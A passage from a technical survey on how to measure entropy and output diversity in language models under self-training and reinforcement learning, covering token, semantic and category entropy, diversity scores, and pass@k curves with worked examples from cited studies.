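The crossing points differ between models. OLMo-2-1B and a German GPT-2 had the same ordering at somewhat different temperatures. When Srivastava trained GPT-2 with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights, the interval was 0.88 to 0.96, entirely below temperature 1. A threshold for one of these entropies therefore needs testing on the model and sampler it will be used with.

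### Variation within and between contexts

Word-frequency entropy can be high even when a model is almost certain of every token. To see why, take the next-token distributions from many contexts and average them into one pooled distribution. Write C for the collision probability of a distribution, the sum of its squared probabilities. Srivastava uses the identity

C(pooled) = C̄ − V,

where C̄ is the average collision probability within a context and V is the variance of each token's probability across contexts, summed over tokens. It is the same kind of identity as the earlier one that split p̄(1 − p̄) into variation within prompts and between them.

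Suppose a model is certain to write "yes" in one context and "no" in another. Then C̄ is 1, V is 0.5 and the pooled collision probability is 0.5. That corresponds to a pooled collision entropy of one bit, although the model has no uncertainty in either context.

Srivastava measured both parts for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 200 fixed 48-token passages from four books. At temperature 0.1, C̄ was 0.90 and V was 0.88. The pooled distribution had 5.65 bits of collision entropy, while the average within-context concentration corresponds to 0.14 bits, so nearly all the variety came from differences between the passages.

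Pooling the words from responses to all anchor prompts into one entropy score mixes the variety of the prompts with the variety of the model's responses to each prompt. Self-training could make the response to every prompt nearly deterministic while the pooled score stayed high. A measure of sharpening should therefore compute entropy within each prompt and then average over prompts.

### Entropy and reward in reinforcement learning

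Much of the evidence on token entropy comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which software checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted performance R to policy entropy H with

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are positive constants estimated from data. Performance rises as entropy falls. Since entropy can't go below zero, performance can't exceed b − a, which *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes as the theoretical maximum for the training run.

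Cui and colleagues trained eleven open checkpoints from four model families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. These percentages should be similar because the formula is close to a straight line at low entropy. For a model that starts at 0.5 nats, for example, the formula predicts 78% of the total gain by the time entropy has fallen by 73%. On this account, performance levels off because the model has little entropy left to lose.

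Some later results fit this account. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO lost most of its entropy by about step 175 and its test score then levelled off, while a method that kept entropy stable kept improving. Cui and colleagues also tried restricting the updates that reduce entropy most. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, their methods beat plain GRPO by an average of 2.0 points on a 7B model and 6.4 points on a 32B model. These gains suggest that the ceiling applies to runs in which nothing maintains entropy, and isn't a fixed property of the model.

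Jin and colleagues tested the link more directly by adding an entropy bonus during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus. The model therefore improved without a lasting loss of entropy, which is inconsistent with the formula if a and b are fixed.

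They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. If the formula held on every benchmark, all seven correlations would be close to −1. The correlation was −0.89 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, but +0.63 on the instruction-following benchmark IF-Eval and +0.42 on AIME 2024. The other four were between −0.15 and +0.09. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a similar conflict in the wider literature, where some studies improve performance by preserving entropy and others by minimising it. A fall in token entropy is therefore poor evidence of improvement or damage unless you also measure performance.

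### The dispute over direction

Researchers also disagree about whether self-distillation and reinforcement learning raise or lower token entropy. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives extra information, such as a correct solution, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, compared self-distillation with GRPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The average token entropies were:

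| Stage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.378 | 0.100 |
| After GRPO | 0.401 | 0.291 |
| After self-distillation | 0.248 | 0.099 |

GRPO raised entropy in both models. Self-distillation lowered it in the first and left it almost unchanged in the second.

Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to the teacher's access to the solution. When they showed the DeepSeek model a full solution before it answered, its token entropy fell from 0.385 to 0.218. It also used ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", only 8.8 times per response, down from 182.5. Without the solution, entropy at these words averaged 1.34, about 3.5 times the overall average. The student and teacher also disagreed more than usual at these words, so training pushed harder to change the student's predictions there. *Does self-distillation improve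 reasoning?* (2026) lists three other papers that found self-distillation losses concentrated on high-entropy tokens expressing uncertainty.

In this case token entropy changed together with how often the model expressed uncertainty. Responses contained an average of 21.4 expressions of uncertainty before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after self-distillation, as counted by GPT-5.4. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% when the teacher saw the full solution. The effect was stronger when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, because a more confident student then produced a more confident teacher.

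*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a version of self-distillation in which the teacher sees a correct response sampled from the student. Common solutions are more likely to be sampled as the example, and the teacher then gives more probability to responses that resemble it. In the paper's theory, if the base model gives one correct response three times the probability of another, ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty keeps the ratio at three because both earn the same reward. Ideal self-distillation increases the ratio if the examples support the more common response more strongly.

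The entropy results varied by task. In one task, Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a graph whose routes passed through different concepts, such as birds or fruits. Self-distillation gave lower token entropy than GRPO and explored the fewest concepts. But adding a reward for varied routes made GRPO explore more concepts without a distinguishable change in token entropy. On multiple-choice science questions, self-distillation had higher token entropy than GRPO but was less likely to find a correct answer within 16 attempts. For Qwen3-8B, the average success rates within 16 attempts were 78.7% for self-distillation and 83.6% for GRPO.

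Nicolicioiu and colleagues compare self-distillation only with GRPO, whereas Kim and colleagues also compare each method with the starting model. Higher entropy after self-distillation than after GRPO doesn't show that self-distillation raised entropy above its initial level. The papers also used different tasks and gave the teacher different information, so neither result establishes how self-distillation affects entropy in general.

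The disagreement about GRPO may have a simpler cause, a difference in clipping limits. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that entropy commonly collapses under GRPO, based on experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Rath and colleagues saw it fall slightly in a 1.5B model. Kim and colleagues saw it rise, but with a different limit. GRPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the response. By default, once a rewarded token's probability has grown by 20%, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further in that batch. This limits rare tokens most, because a token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012.

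Jin and colleagues found that entropy collapsed at the default clipping limit of 20% but rose at 28%, because rare tokens in rewarded responses could gain more probability. They also found that more updates on each batch strengthened the change in either direction. Kim and colleagues used a 28% limit and made two or four updates per batch, which could explain why entropy rose in their experiment, although testing this would require rerunning it at 20%. Rath and colleagues made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect because the probabilities had not yet diverged. Entropy also fell when Jin and colleagues removed clipping.

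### Text entropy rate

Some providers don't release token probabilities, and old experiments may have saved only their text. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, estimates entropy from the text alone by measuring how soon each phrase becomes new. For every position i in a document of n words, let Λᵢ be the length of the shortest phrase starting there that hasn't appeared earlier in the document. The entropy rate in bits per word is

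Ĥ = n log₂ n / Σ Λᵢ.

Repetitive text has longer matches and a lower entropy rate. In a document of 1,500 words, an average Λ of 2 gives about 5.3 bits per word and an average of 10 gives about 1.1. The estimate is too high for short documents because early words have little preceding text to match, so Mitchell used the first 1,500 words of each document and discarded shorter documents.

Mitchell compared this text measure with token entropy on 197 documents by GPT-4o. The token entropies were approximate because the provider returned probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. A regression that allowed for differences between four kinds of writing explained about 75% of the variation in the text measure. But on 80 documents from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Token entropy in these documents depended mostly on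 the topic, which had little to do with how often the text repeated phrases.

Mitchell then fine-tuned the Llama model on its own text for six rounds in a continual loop. Within topics, the two measures tended to change together, with an average rank correlation of 0.45. By round 6, the text entropy rate was 0.79 bits per word. For a 1,500-word document, that means an average Λ of about 13, which indicates heavy repetition.

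The measure detects repetition only within each document. If a model answers every request with the same essay, word for word, each copy has a high entropy rate as long as the essay itself is varied, even though the model has become deterministic. Joining the responses into one document would reveal the exact repetition, but not a fixed opinion expressed in new words each time.

### Fixed behaviour and varied wording

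Token entropy is a limited measure of a model's dispositions because it also includes variation in wording, which can be much larger. The entropy of a model's responses to a prompt is the entropy of its behaviour plus the average entropy of the wording within each behaviour. Suppose responses are 200 tokens long and average 0.3 bits per token, for a total of 60 bits. If there are two possible behaviours, the choice between them can account for at most one of those bits.

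If the probability of the favoured behaviour rises from 0.60 to 0.998, the entropy of the behaviour falls from 0.97 to 0.02 bits. Spread over 200 tokens, the loss is less than 0.005 bits per token, or about 1.6% of the average token entropy. A slight increase in the variety of wording would cancel this loss, so token entropy would stay the same even as the minority behaviour almost disappeared.

Low average token entropy can be misleading. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, of which 199 are routine and have 0.01 bits of entropy each. The other token determines which of two behaviours follows, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The average is about 0.015 bits, which looks nearly deterministic, but the less likely behaviour still occurs in 40% of responses.

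Entropy varies within a response, so it is worth saving the value at each position as well as the average. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". If a prompt requires "yes" or "no" as the first word, you can compute the probability of each behaviour directly from the logits at that position.

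Free-form advice rarely depends on one identifiable token. A cautious response to someone who wants to quit a job might begin with "Don't", "Before" or "Have". If the model becomes certain to advise caution but keeps using all three openings equally often, the first token still has 1.58 bits of entropy.

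## Measuring diversity of meaning and form

Token entropy mixes variation in wording with variation in what the responses mean or do. To separate the two, you can sample several responses to one prompt and compare the complete texts. The result depends on what you count as a difference. A diversity score based on shared phrases can rise while the responses converge on one meaning, and responses that differ in meaning can still all be refusals.

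### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy treats answers with the same meaning as a single outcome. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the measure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find questions on which a model gives arbitrary wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. The procedure has four steps:

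1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Test pairs of answers for mutual entailment. Answer A entails answer B if B must be true whenever A is true. A language model or a smaller trained classifier makes this judgement in both directions.
3. Put answers that entail each other in one group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France.
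4. Estimate the probability p of each group and compute H = −Σ p log p.

If token probabilities are available, the fourth step adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. Otherwise, each group's share of the samples serves as its probability. This second version, called discrete semantic entropy, performed about as well in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues.

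Suppose ten answers to a question at round 0 form groups of seven, two and one. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats.

Some rounds later, the answers form groups of nine and one, and the entropy is 0.33 nats. If all ten answers were worded differently in both rounds, the entropy of the exact texts would stay at 2.30 nats.

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of tasks and models, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one in about 79% of comparisons, compared with 69% for entropy computed from the token sequences. Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero. A fall in semantic entropy across rounds therefore shows that the answers agree more, but doesn't show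 that they are right more often.

### Small samples

Ten samples give a noisy estimate. If the most common answer has a true probability of 0.7 in both rounds, it will still appear nine or more times in 15% of ten-sample batches. The change from 7/2/1 to 9/1 on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of sharpening, and averaging over many anchor prompts is essential.

Averaging does not remove the bias in discrete semantic entropy, though. Estimates are too low on average because small samples miss rare groups. With true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.80 nats, but the average estimate from ten samples is 0.69. If the probabilities sharpen to 0.9 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.33 and the average estimate is 0.27. The measured fall is then 0.42 nats when the real fall is 0.48, so the estimates understate the sharpening.

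McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same bias in five instruction-tuned models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Their reference value came from 100 samples and the models' token probabilities, and estimates from ten samples fell below it on average. They then compared several corrections, which all begin with the groups that appear only once. If a sample contains many such singletons, there are probably other groups that it missed. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the share of total probability that belongs to the observed groups, is

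C = 1 − (number of singletons)/n.

The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each group's share p by C. It then divides each group's contribution by the estimated chance that the group would appear in n samples at all:

H = −Σ Cp log(Cp) / (1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ).

The 7/2/1 and 9/1 samples each have one singleton, so C is 0.9 for both. The estimate rises from 0.80 to 1.00 nats for the first sample and from 0.33 to 0.53 nats for the second, so the difference between them stays at 0.48 nats.

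The formula fails if every answer is a singleton, because C is then zero. McCabe and colleagues propose a hybrid that then estimates the number of groups from the strength of the entailments between answers. Otherwise, it uses the larger of this estimate and the Good–Turing one. On biomedical questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the mean squared error was 1.68 without correction, 1.06 with Chao–Shen and 0.80 with the hybrid. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines the same two kinds of evidence differently and reports gains mainly at the smallest sample counts. *SENECA* (2026) works on the missing mass (the total probability of the unobserved groups), which is the weak point of Chao–Shen.

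The Good–Turing and Chao–Shen corrections have no effect when all ten answers agree. The estimated coverage is then 1 and the estimated entropy is zero, although an answer with probability 0.1 is absent from 35% of batches of ten. Sharpening leads to such agreement, so the corrections are most useful in the early rounds. In the example above, switching from the uncorrected to the Chao–Shen estimate between rounds would add 0.20 nats even if the model had not changed.

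### Grouping errors

The entailment test can separate answers that most people would treat as the same. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when a television service was launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method placed the answers in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

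An error of this kind can look like sharpening. If six of ten answers give the full date at round 0 and four give only the year, the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats. If training then makes the model always give the full date, the entropy falls to zero, even though the model's belief about the date never varied. Reading a few dozen groups from the first and last rounds is a quick way to catch this.

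The usual algorithm takes the answers one at a time and adds each to an existing group if it matches. The groups can also depend on the order of the answers, because entailment judgements are not always consistent. A may match B and B may match C while A does not match C. Shuffling the answers and repeating the grouping shows how much the order affects the result.

Long responses are harder still, because two paragraphs that both advise against quitting a job rarely entail each other when each contains reasons the other lacks. Farquhar and colleagues met this problem with biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. They divided the biographies into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim could answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This works for facts, but for advice or refusals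 the individual claims may matter less than the overall stance.

### Scores for a set of responses

Several older scores can be computed without grouping the responses. You calculate each score from a set of responses to one prompt, then average over prompts.

Distinct-n generalizes the four-word score in Liu and Han's seed experiments to sequences of n words. Any new phrase raises the score, even nonsense, and the score falls as the amount of text grows. Five copies of a response made of 50 different words have a distinct-1 of 0.2, and ten copies have 0.1.

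Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a version that tries to correct for length. If U is the number of different sequences, T the total number and V the vocabulary size, the expectation-adjusted score is

U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ)).

The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in T uniform draws from V possibilities. For 16 responses of 300 words and a vocabulary of 100,000, T is 4,800 and the denominator is about 4,690, so the correction changes the score by only about 2%. Real text repeats common words far more often than uniform draws would, so the correction removes only part of the score's dependence on length.

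Self-BLEU measures how much a set of responses repeat one another, using BLEU, a score from machine translation. To compute BLEU, you find the share of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts, take the geometric mean of the four shares and apply a penalty if the text is too short. For self-BLEU, you score every response with all the others as references and average the results, so high values mean low diversity. Self-BLEU rises with the number of samples even if the model is unchanged, because each response has more references in which a phrase can recur.

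Mean embedding distance uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector so that texts with related content lie close together. With K responses and vectors e₁ to e_K, the score is

1 − (average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs).

Embedding distance reflects differences in overall content and is largely insensitive to phrasing. Its expected value doesn't depend on the number of samples, which helps when comparing sets of different sizes. But embeddings depend heavily on topic, so "You should quit" and "You should not quit" can lie close together. Many encoders also process only the first few hundred tokens, so they miss any variation in the rest of a long response. Karouzos and colleagues found that mathematics answers averaging 137 words had half the embedding distance of truthfulness answers averaging 142 words, so length alone cannot explain the differences between tasks.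 This comparison doesn't test what happens when responses to the same prompts get longer.

The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different items in a set. You place the similarities between all pairs of responses in a K-by-K matrix, divide it by K and find its eigenvalues λ. The score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The Vendi score equals 1 if all responses are identical and K if they are completely dissimilar. If similarity is 1 within a meaning group and 0 between groups, the eigenvalues are each group's share of the responses, and the score is the exponential of the discrete semantic entropy. In this case, the 7/2/1 sample contains 2.23 effective answers and the 9/1 sample contains 1.38.

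The Vendi score is harder to interpret with graded similarities. If every pair among 16 responses has a similarity of 0.9, the score is 1.76, even though the responses form no separate clusters. With 100 such responses, the score rises to 2.18, but the mean embedding distance stays at 0.1. A Vendi score near 2 can therefore come from two distinct kinds of response or from many slight variations on one.

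| Score | High value means | Effect of more samples | Effect of longer responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Few repeated phrases | Lowers it | Lower it |
| Self-BLEU | Many shared phrases | Raises it | Usually raise it |
| Mean embedding distance | Different overall content | None on average | Depends on the encoder |
| Vendi score | Many dissimilar responses | Raises it | Depends on the similarity measure |

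None of these scores measures whether the varied responses are good. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark, addresses this with prompts that have many acceptable answers. A trained classifier groups answers that a user would regard as equivalent, and one score is the number of groups. A second score counts quality only for the first answer in each group, so repeated answers add nothing and poor answers add little. The second score suits a self-training loop well, because a degrading model can produce more varied text by making less sense.

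### Diversity loss in the Olmo 3 models

Karouzos and colleagues used these scores to find where a model loses diversity during post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. These were the base model and three groups of models trained from it. The Think models reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The study shows how the measures behave when a model loses diversity, although it didn't use a self-training loop and much of the fine-tuning data came from other models.

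For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 responses at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 and removed the reasoning text. The table gives the average change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Line | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
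| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their diversity when they learned to imitate reasoning traces from two teacher models. The Instruct models lost much more during preference training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute these different paths to the composition of the data, but the models also had different starting points. Instruct fine-tuning began with the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost diversity, so the Instruct figure of −38 includes a partial recovery from −62. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the broader data from that of retraining a collapsed model.

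The low sampling temperature does not explain losses this large. When Karouzos and colleagues changed the base model's settings from temperature 1 and top-p 0.7 to those used in the study, its embedding distance fell by only 11%.

Scores for wording and meaning often moved in opposite directions. On creative writing prompts, embedding distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while the adjusted distinct-n score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The stories became more similar in meaning even as their phrasing became more varied. A team that tracked only distinct-n would have concluded that post-training made the writing much more diverse. On grade-school mathematics, both scores fell.

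Some loss of diversity is desirable, because part of the variety comes from wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the embedding distance among all responses fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the final Instruct model. Among correct responses alone it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, so most of the lost variety consisted of programs that didn't work. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, the distance among correct responses fell from 0.333 to 0.155, nearly as much as among all responses. These comparisons are imperfect because they include only prompts with at least two correct responses, and the base model had fewer of those.

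The study also tested whether the Think models would regain diversity if they skipped their reasoning. On grade-school mathematics they did not, and the distance stayed at about 0.05. On summarisation, the final Think model's distance rose without reasoning from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. These increases contradict Karouzos and colleagues' general conclusion that skipping reasoning does not restore diversity. The summaries also got much worse. On the news articles, a judge model preferred them to the reference summaries in 50% of cases, down from 98%. Some of the regained diversity may therefore have come from mistakes.

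The fourth score in the study comes closest to measuring disagreement. A classifier estimates whether one response entails or contradicts another, and the score exceeds 1 when contradictions outweigh entailments. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, the Think model's embedding distance fell by 78%, but its contradiction score stayed above 1, at 1.04. The Instruct model's contradiction score fell to 0.95. The Think model's responses had become similar in content and phrasing while still making incompatible claims. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence. They also note that a model can lose particular viewpoints while still scoring high on general measures.

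### Surface markers and syntax

Diversity of form can also change unevenly within a loop. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, ran continual loops on five models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Pythia with 2.8 billion. Each model went through ten rounds of training. Each of its eleven generations, including the original, produced 3,000 texts of 256 tokens at temperature 0.9.

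Liu counted 17 features and ranked them by structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations each requires. Connecting words such as "however" and hedges such as "perhaps" have depth 0 because they can appear almost anywhere. Questions and passives have depth 2, and the subjunctive ("if she were here") has depth 3. In GPT-2, connecting words rose by 126% and hedges by 44%, while question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%.

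Common measures of complexity rose during the same rounds. The share of distinct words in each 100-word window (distinct-1 at a fixed length) went from 89% to 98%, and the average parse-tree depth went from 3.8 to 5.6. Someone looking only at these measures would have seen richer text, although questions had almost vanished.

The pattern is less clear in the other models. The table shows the average change in each feature group for the four models with published group averages.

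| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 (subjunctive only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

Outside GPT-2, features of depth 2 mostly lagged behind the surface markers but did not collapse. In Pythia-1.4B, a 723% rise in parentheses accounts for most of the 131% increase. The rank correlation between depth and rate of decline was 0.54 across all five models. For GPT-2 alone it was 0.37, which is not statistically significant with 17 features.

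A control run suggests that self-generated data caused the changes in GPT-2. When Liu trained it on fresh human text for the same number of rounds, no feature changed by more than about 5% a round, whereas self-training had reduced question marks by an average of 22% a round. The rise in surface markers depended on the sampler. In a shorter loop at temperature 1 without truncation, depth-0 features fell by 11% and depth-2 features by 26.5%. The main runs' repetition penalty of 1.1, the same setting that distorted one of Srivastava's entropy trends, may have contributed to the rise in word variety.

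Liu warns against using the depth pattern for early warning from a single short run. Three GPT-2 runs of six generations gave correlations of only 0.09 to 0.18. Tracking individual features alongside the totals is more practical. A rise in hedging could matter for a disposition such as caution, but counts pooled over all prompts can show amplification but not sharpening.

### Category entropy

You can measure how a disposition sharpens by adapting semantic entropy to use behaviour categories instead of meaning groups. Each response gets one label from a fixed list, such as "refuses", "complies", "asks for clarification" or "other". Category entropy is the entropy of the labels across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If all ten responses to a prompt are refusals, the entropy for that prompt is zero, even if their wording and reasons differ.

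In a precedent from linguistics, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) defined 50 types of grammatical construction in advance and computed Shannon entropy over them through ten generations of re-initialised loops with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Because the list is fixed, every generation has the same possible outcomes, whereas meaning groups have to be formed afresh each time. The study measured entropy over a whole body of text, which suits a question about a language. For dispositions, entropy has to be computed separately for each prompt, because a pooled score also counts the differences between prompts, as it does with word frequencies.

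Semantic entropy and category entropy can move in opposite directions. If each meaning group belongs to a single behaviour, then

semantic entropy = category entropy + average entropy of meaning within each behaviour.

Suppose that at round 0 a model refuses five times out of ten, with a different reason each time, and complies five times with the same content. In a later round it refuses nine times, again for different reasons, and complies once. Semantic entropy rises from 1.50 to 2.30 nats because the responses now have ten different meanings instead of six. Category entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats because nine of the ten responses are now refusals. Distinct-n and embedding distance would probably rise too, since varied refusals have replaced repeated content.

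The general scores can also miss a difference that the categories capture. If five responses begin "Yes, you should take the job" and five begin "No, you should not take the job", and the rest of the text is similar, phrase overlap is high and embedding distance may be small, but category entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two behaviours.

However, category entropy cannot detect narrowing within a category. A model that always complies with a request for a story has a category entropy of zero in every round. If it once wrote ten plots equally often and now writes only one, its semantic entropy falls from 2.30 nats to zero. When the general scores fall but category entropy holds steady, this therefore suggests that content or style has narrowed. When category entropy falls but the general scores hold steady or rise, a disposition has probably sharpened even though the wording is still varied.

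Category entropy doesn't show which behaviour is more common. It is 0.33 nats whether the model refuses nine times in ten or complies nine times in ten, so a reversal between rounds would leave it unchanged. Evaluations therefore need to record the share of each category along with the entropy. With only two behaviours, the entropy can be calculated from either share, so it is useful mainly for lists of three or more.

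The list of categories also determines which changes the score can detect. If "refuses" covers both flat refusals and refusals that suggest an alternative, a model could stop suggesting alternatives without affecting the score. A growing share of responses labelled "other" is a sign that training has produced a behaviour the list doesn't cover. Adding a category means relabelling the saved responses from every earlier round, because splitting a category raises the entropy of any prompt whose responses fall into both parts.

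## Using pass@k curves

Diversity scores measure how much a model's responses differ, but not whether the model can still produce a correct one. For tasks with checkable answers, researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary sampled accuracy. A pass@k curve plots this probability against k. Comparing the curves of successive checkpoints can show that a model has become more reliable on some problems while losing the ability to solve others. The curves can't show whether the model now reaches correct answers in fewer ways.

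### The formula and its estimator

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark score is the average of this quantity over the problems. Since p is unknown, it is tempting to put the measured share of correct samples into the formula, but the result is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an unbiased estimator. You draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

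1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. With 32 samples, 4 of them correct, and k = 8, there are 3,108,105 groups without a correct sample out of 10,518,300. The estimate is 1 − 0.295, or about 0.70.

Putting p = 4/32 into the simple formula gives 0.66 instead. If p is 0.125, then 0.66 is the true value, but other batches of 32 will contain more or fewer correct samples. Over many batches, the simple formula averages about 0.61, while the unbiased estimator averages 0.66.

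Estimates are noisiest when k is close to n. At k = n, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

The best temperature also depends on k. With a 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues obtained the best pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because a large set of attempts is more likely to include a correct one when the attempts vary more. Pass@k curves are therefore comparable only if they are measured with the same sampling settings.

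### What the shape of the curve shows

Pass@k curves can distinguish models that have the same average accuracy. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 0.5. One solves each problem half the time, so its pass@8 is 1 − 0.5⁸, or about 0.996. The other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@8 is still 0.5.

A flat curve means that the model either almost always or almost never solves each problem. The first step of the curve measures this exactly:

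pass@2 − pass@1 = average of p(1 − p).

This is the within-prompt term used earlier to separate narrowing from polarisation. Larger values of k give more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. In the earlier example, majority-vote training split the model's prompts into those it always solved and those it never solved. Average accuracy fell by only 0.05, but pass@8 fell from 0.92 to 0.50.

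### Evidence from repeated training

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, studied repeated self-training with Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the first round, they fine-tuned each model on a dataset's solutions. In later rounds, the model generated 50 responses per problem, and a program checked the final answers against the known ones. They then trained the model on its correct responses, on pairs of correct and incorrect responses, or by alternating between the two methods. Greedy accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds before levelling off. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Mistral-7B went from 61.8% after the first round to 72.8% at its best.

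Wu and colleagues then collected the problems that a later Mistral model answered correctly and the round-1 model did not. When they drew up to 64 samples from the round-1 model, it solved nearly all of these problems at least once. The later rounds had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. However, pass@64 is a weak test of ability, because a model that answers correctly in 5% of samples has a pass@64 of 96%. On CommonsenseQA, one of the four benchmarks, random guessing among the five options would almost always succeed within 64 attempts.

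The variety of both correct and incorrect responses also fell over the rounds. But the 64-sample test covered only problems that the later model had newly solved. Checking whether a model has also lost the ability to solve some problems requires drawing many samples from both checkpoints on the whole benchmark.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for reinforcement learning with verified answers. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B before and after training. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

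Yue and colleagues also measured Qwen2.5-7B at several points during GRPO training on competition mathematics. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, unseen problems | Pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
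| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on unseen problems rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4, so someone tracking only pass@1 would have seen steady improvement.

Results for individual problems suggest that training polarises solve rates. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that a 7B model solved almost every time and the number it never solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

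Lower token entropy explains only part of the loss in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved the trained model's pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the base model's.

### Lucky guesses and the dispute over new abilities

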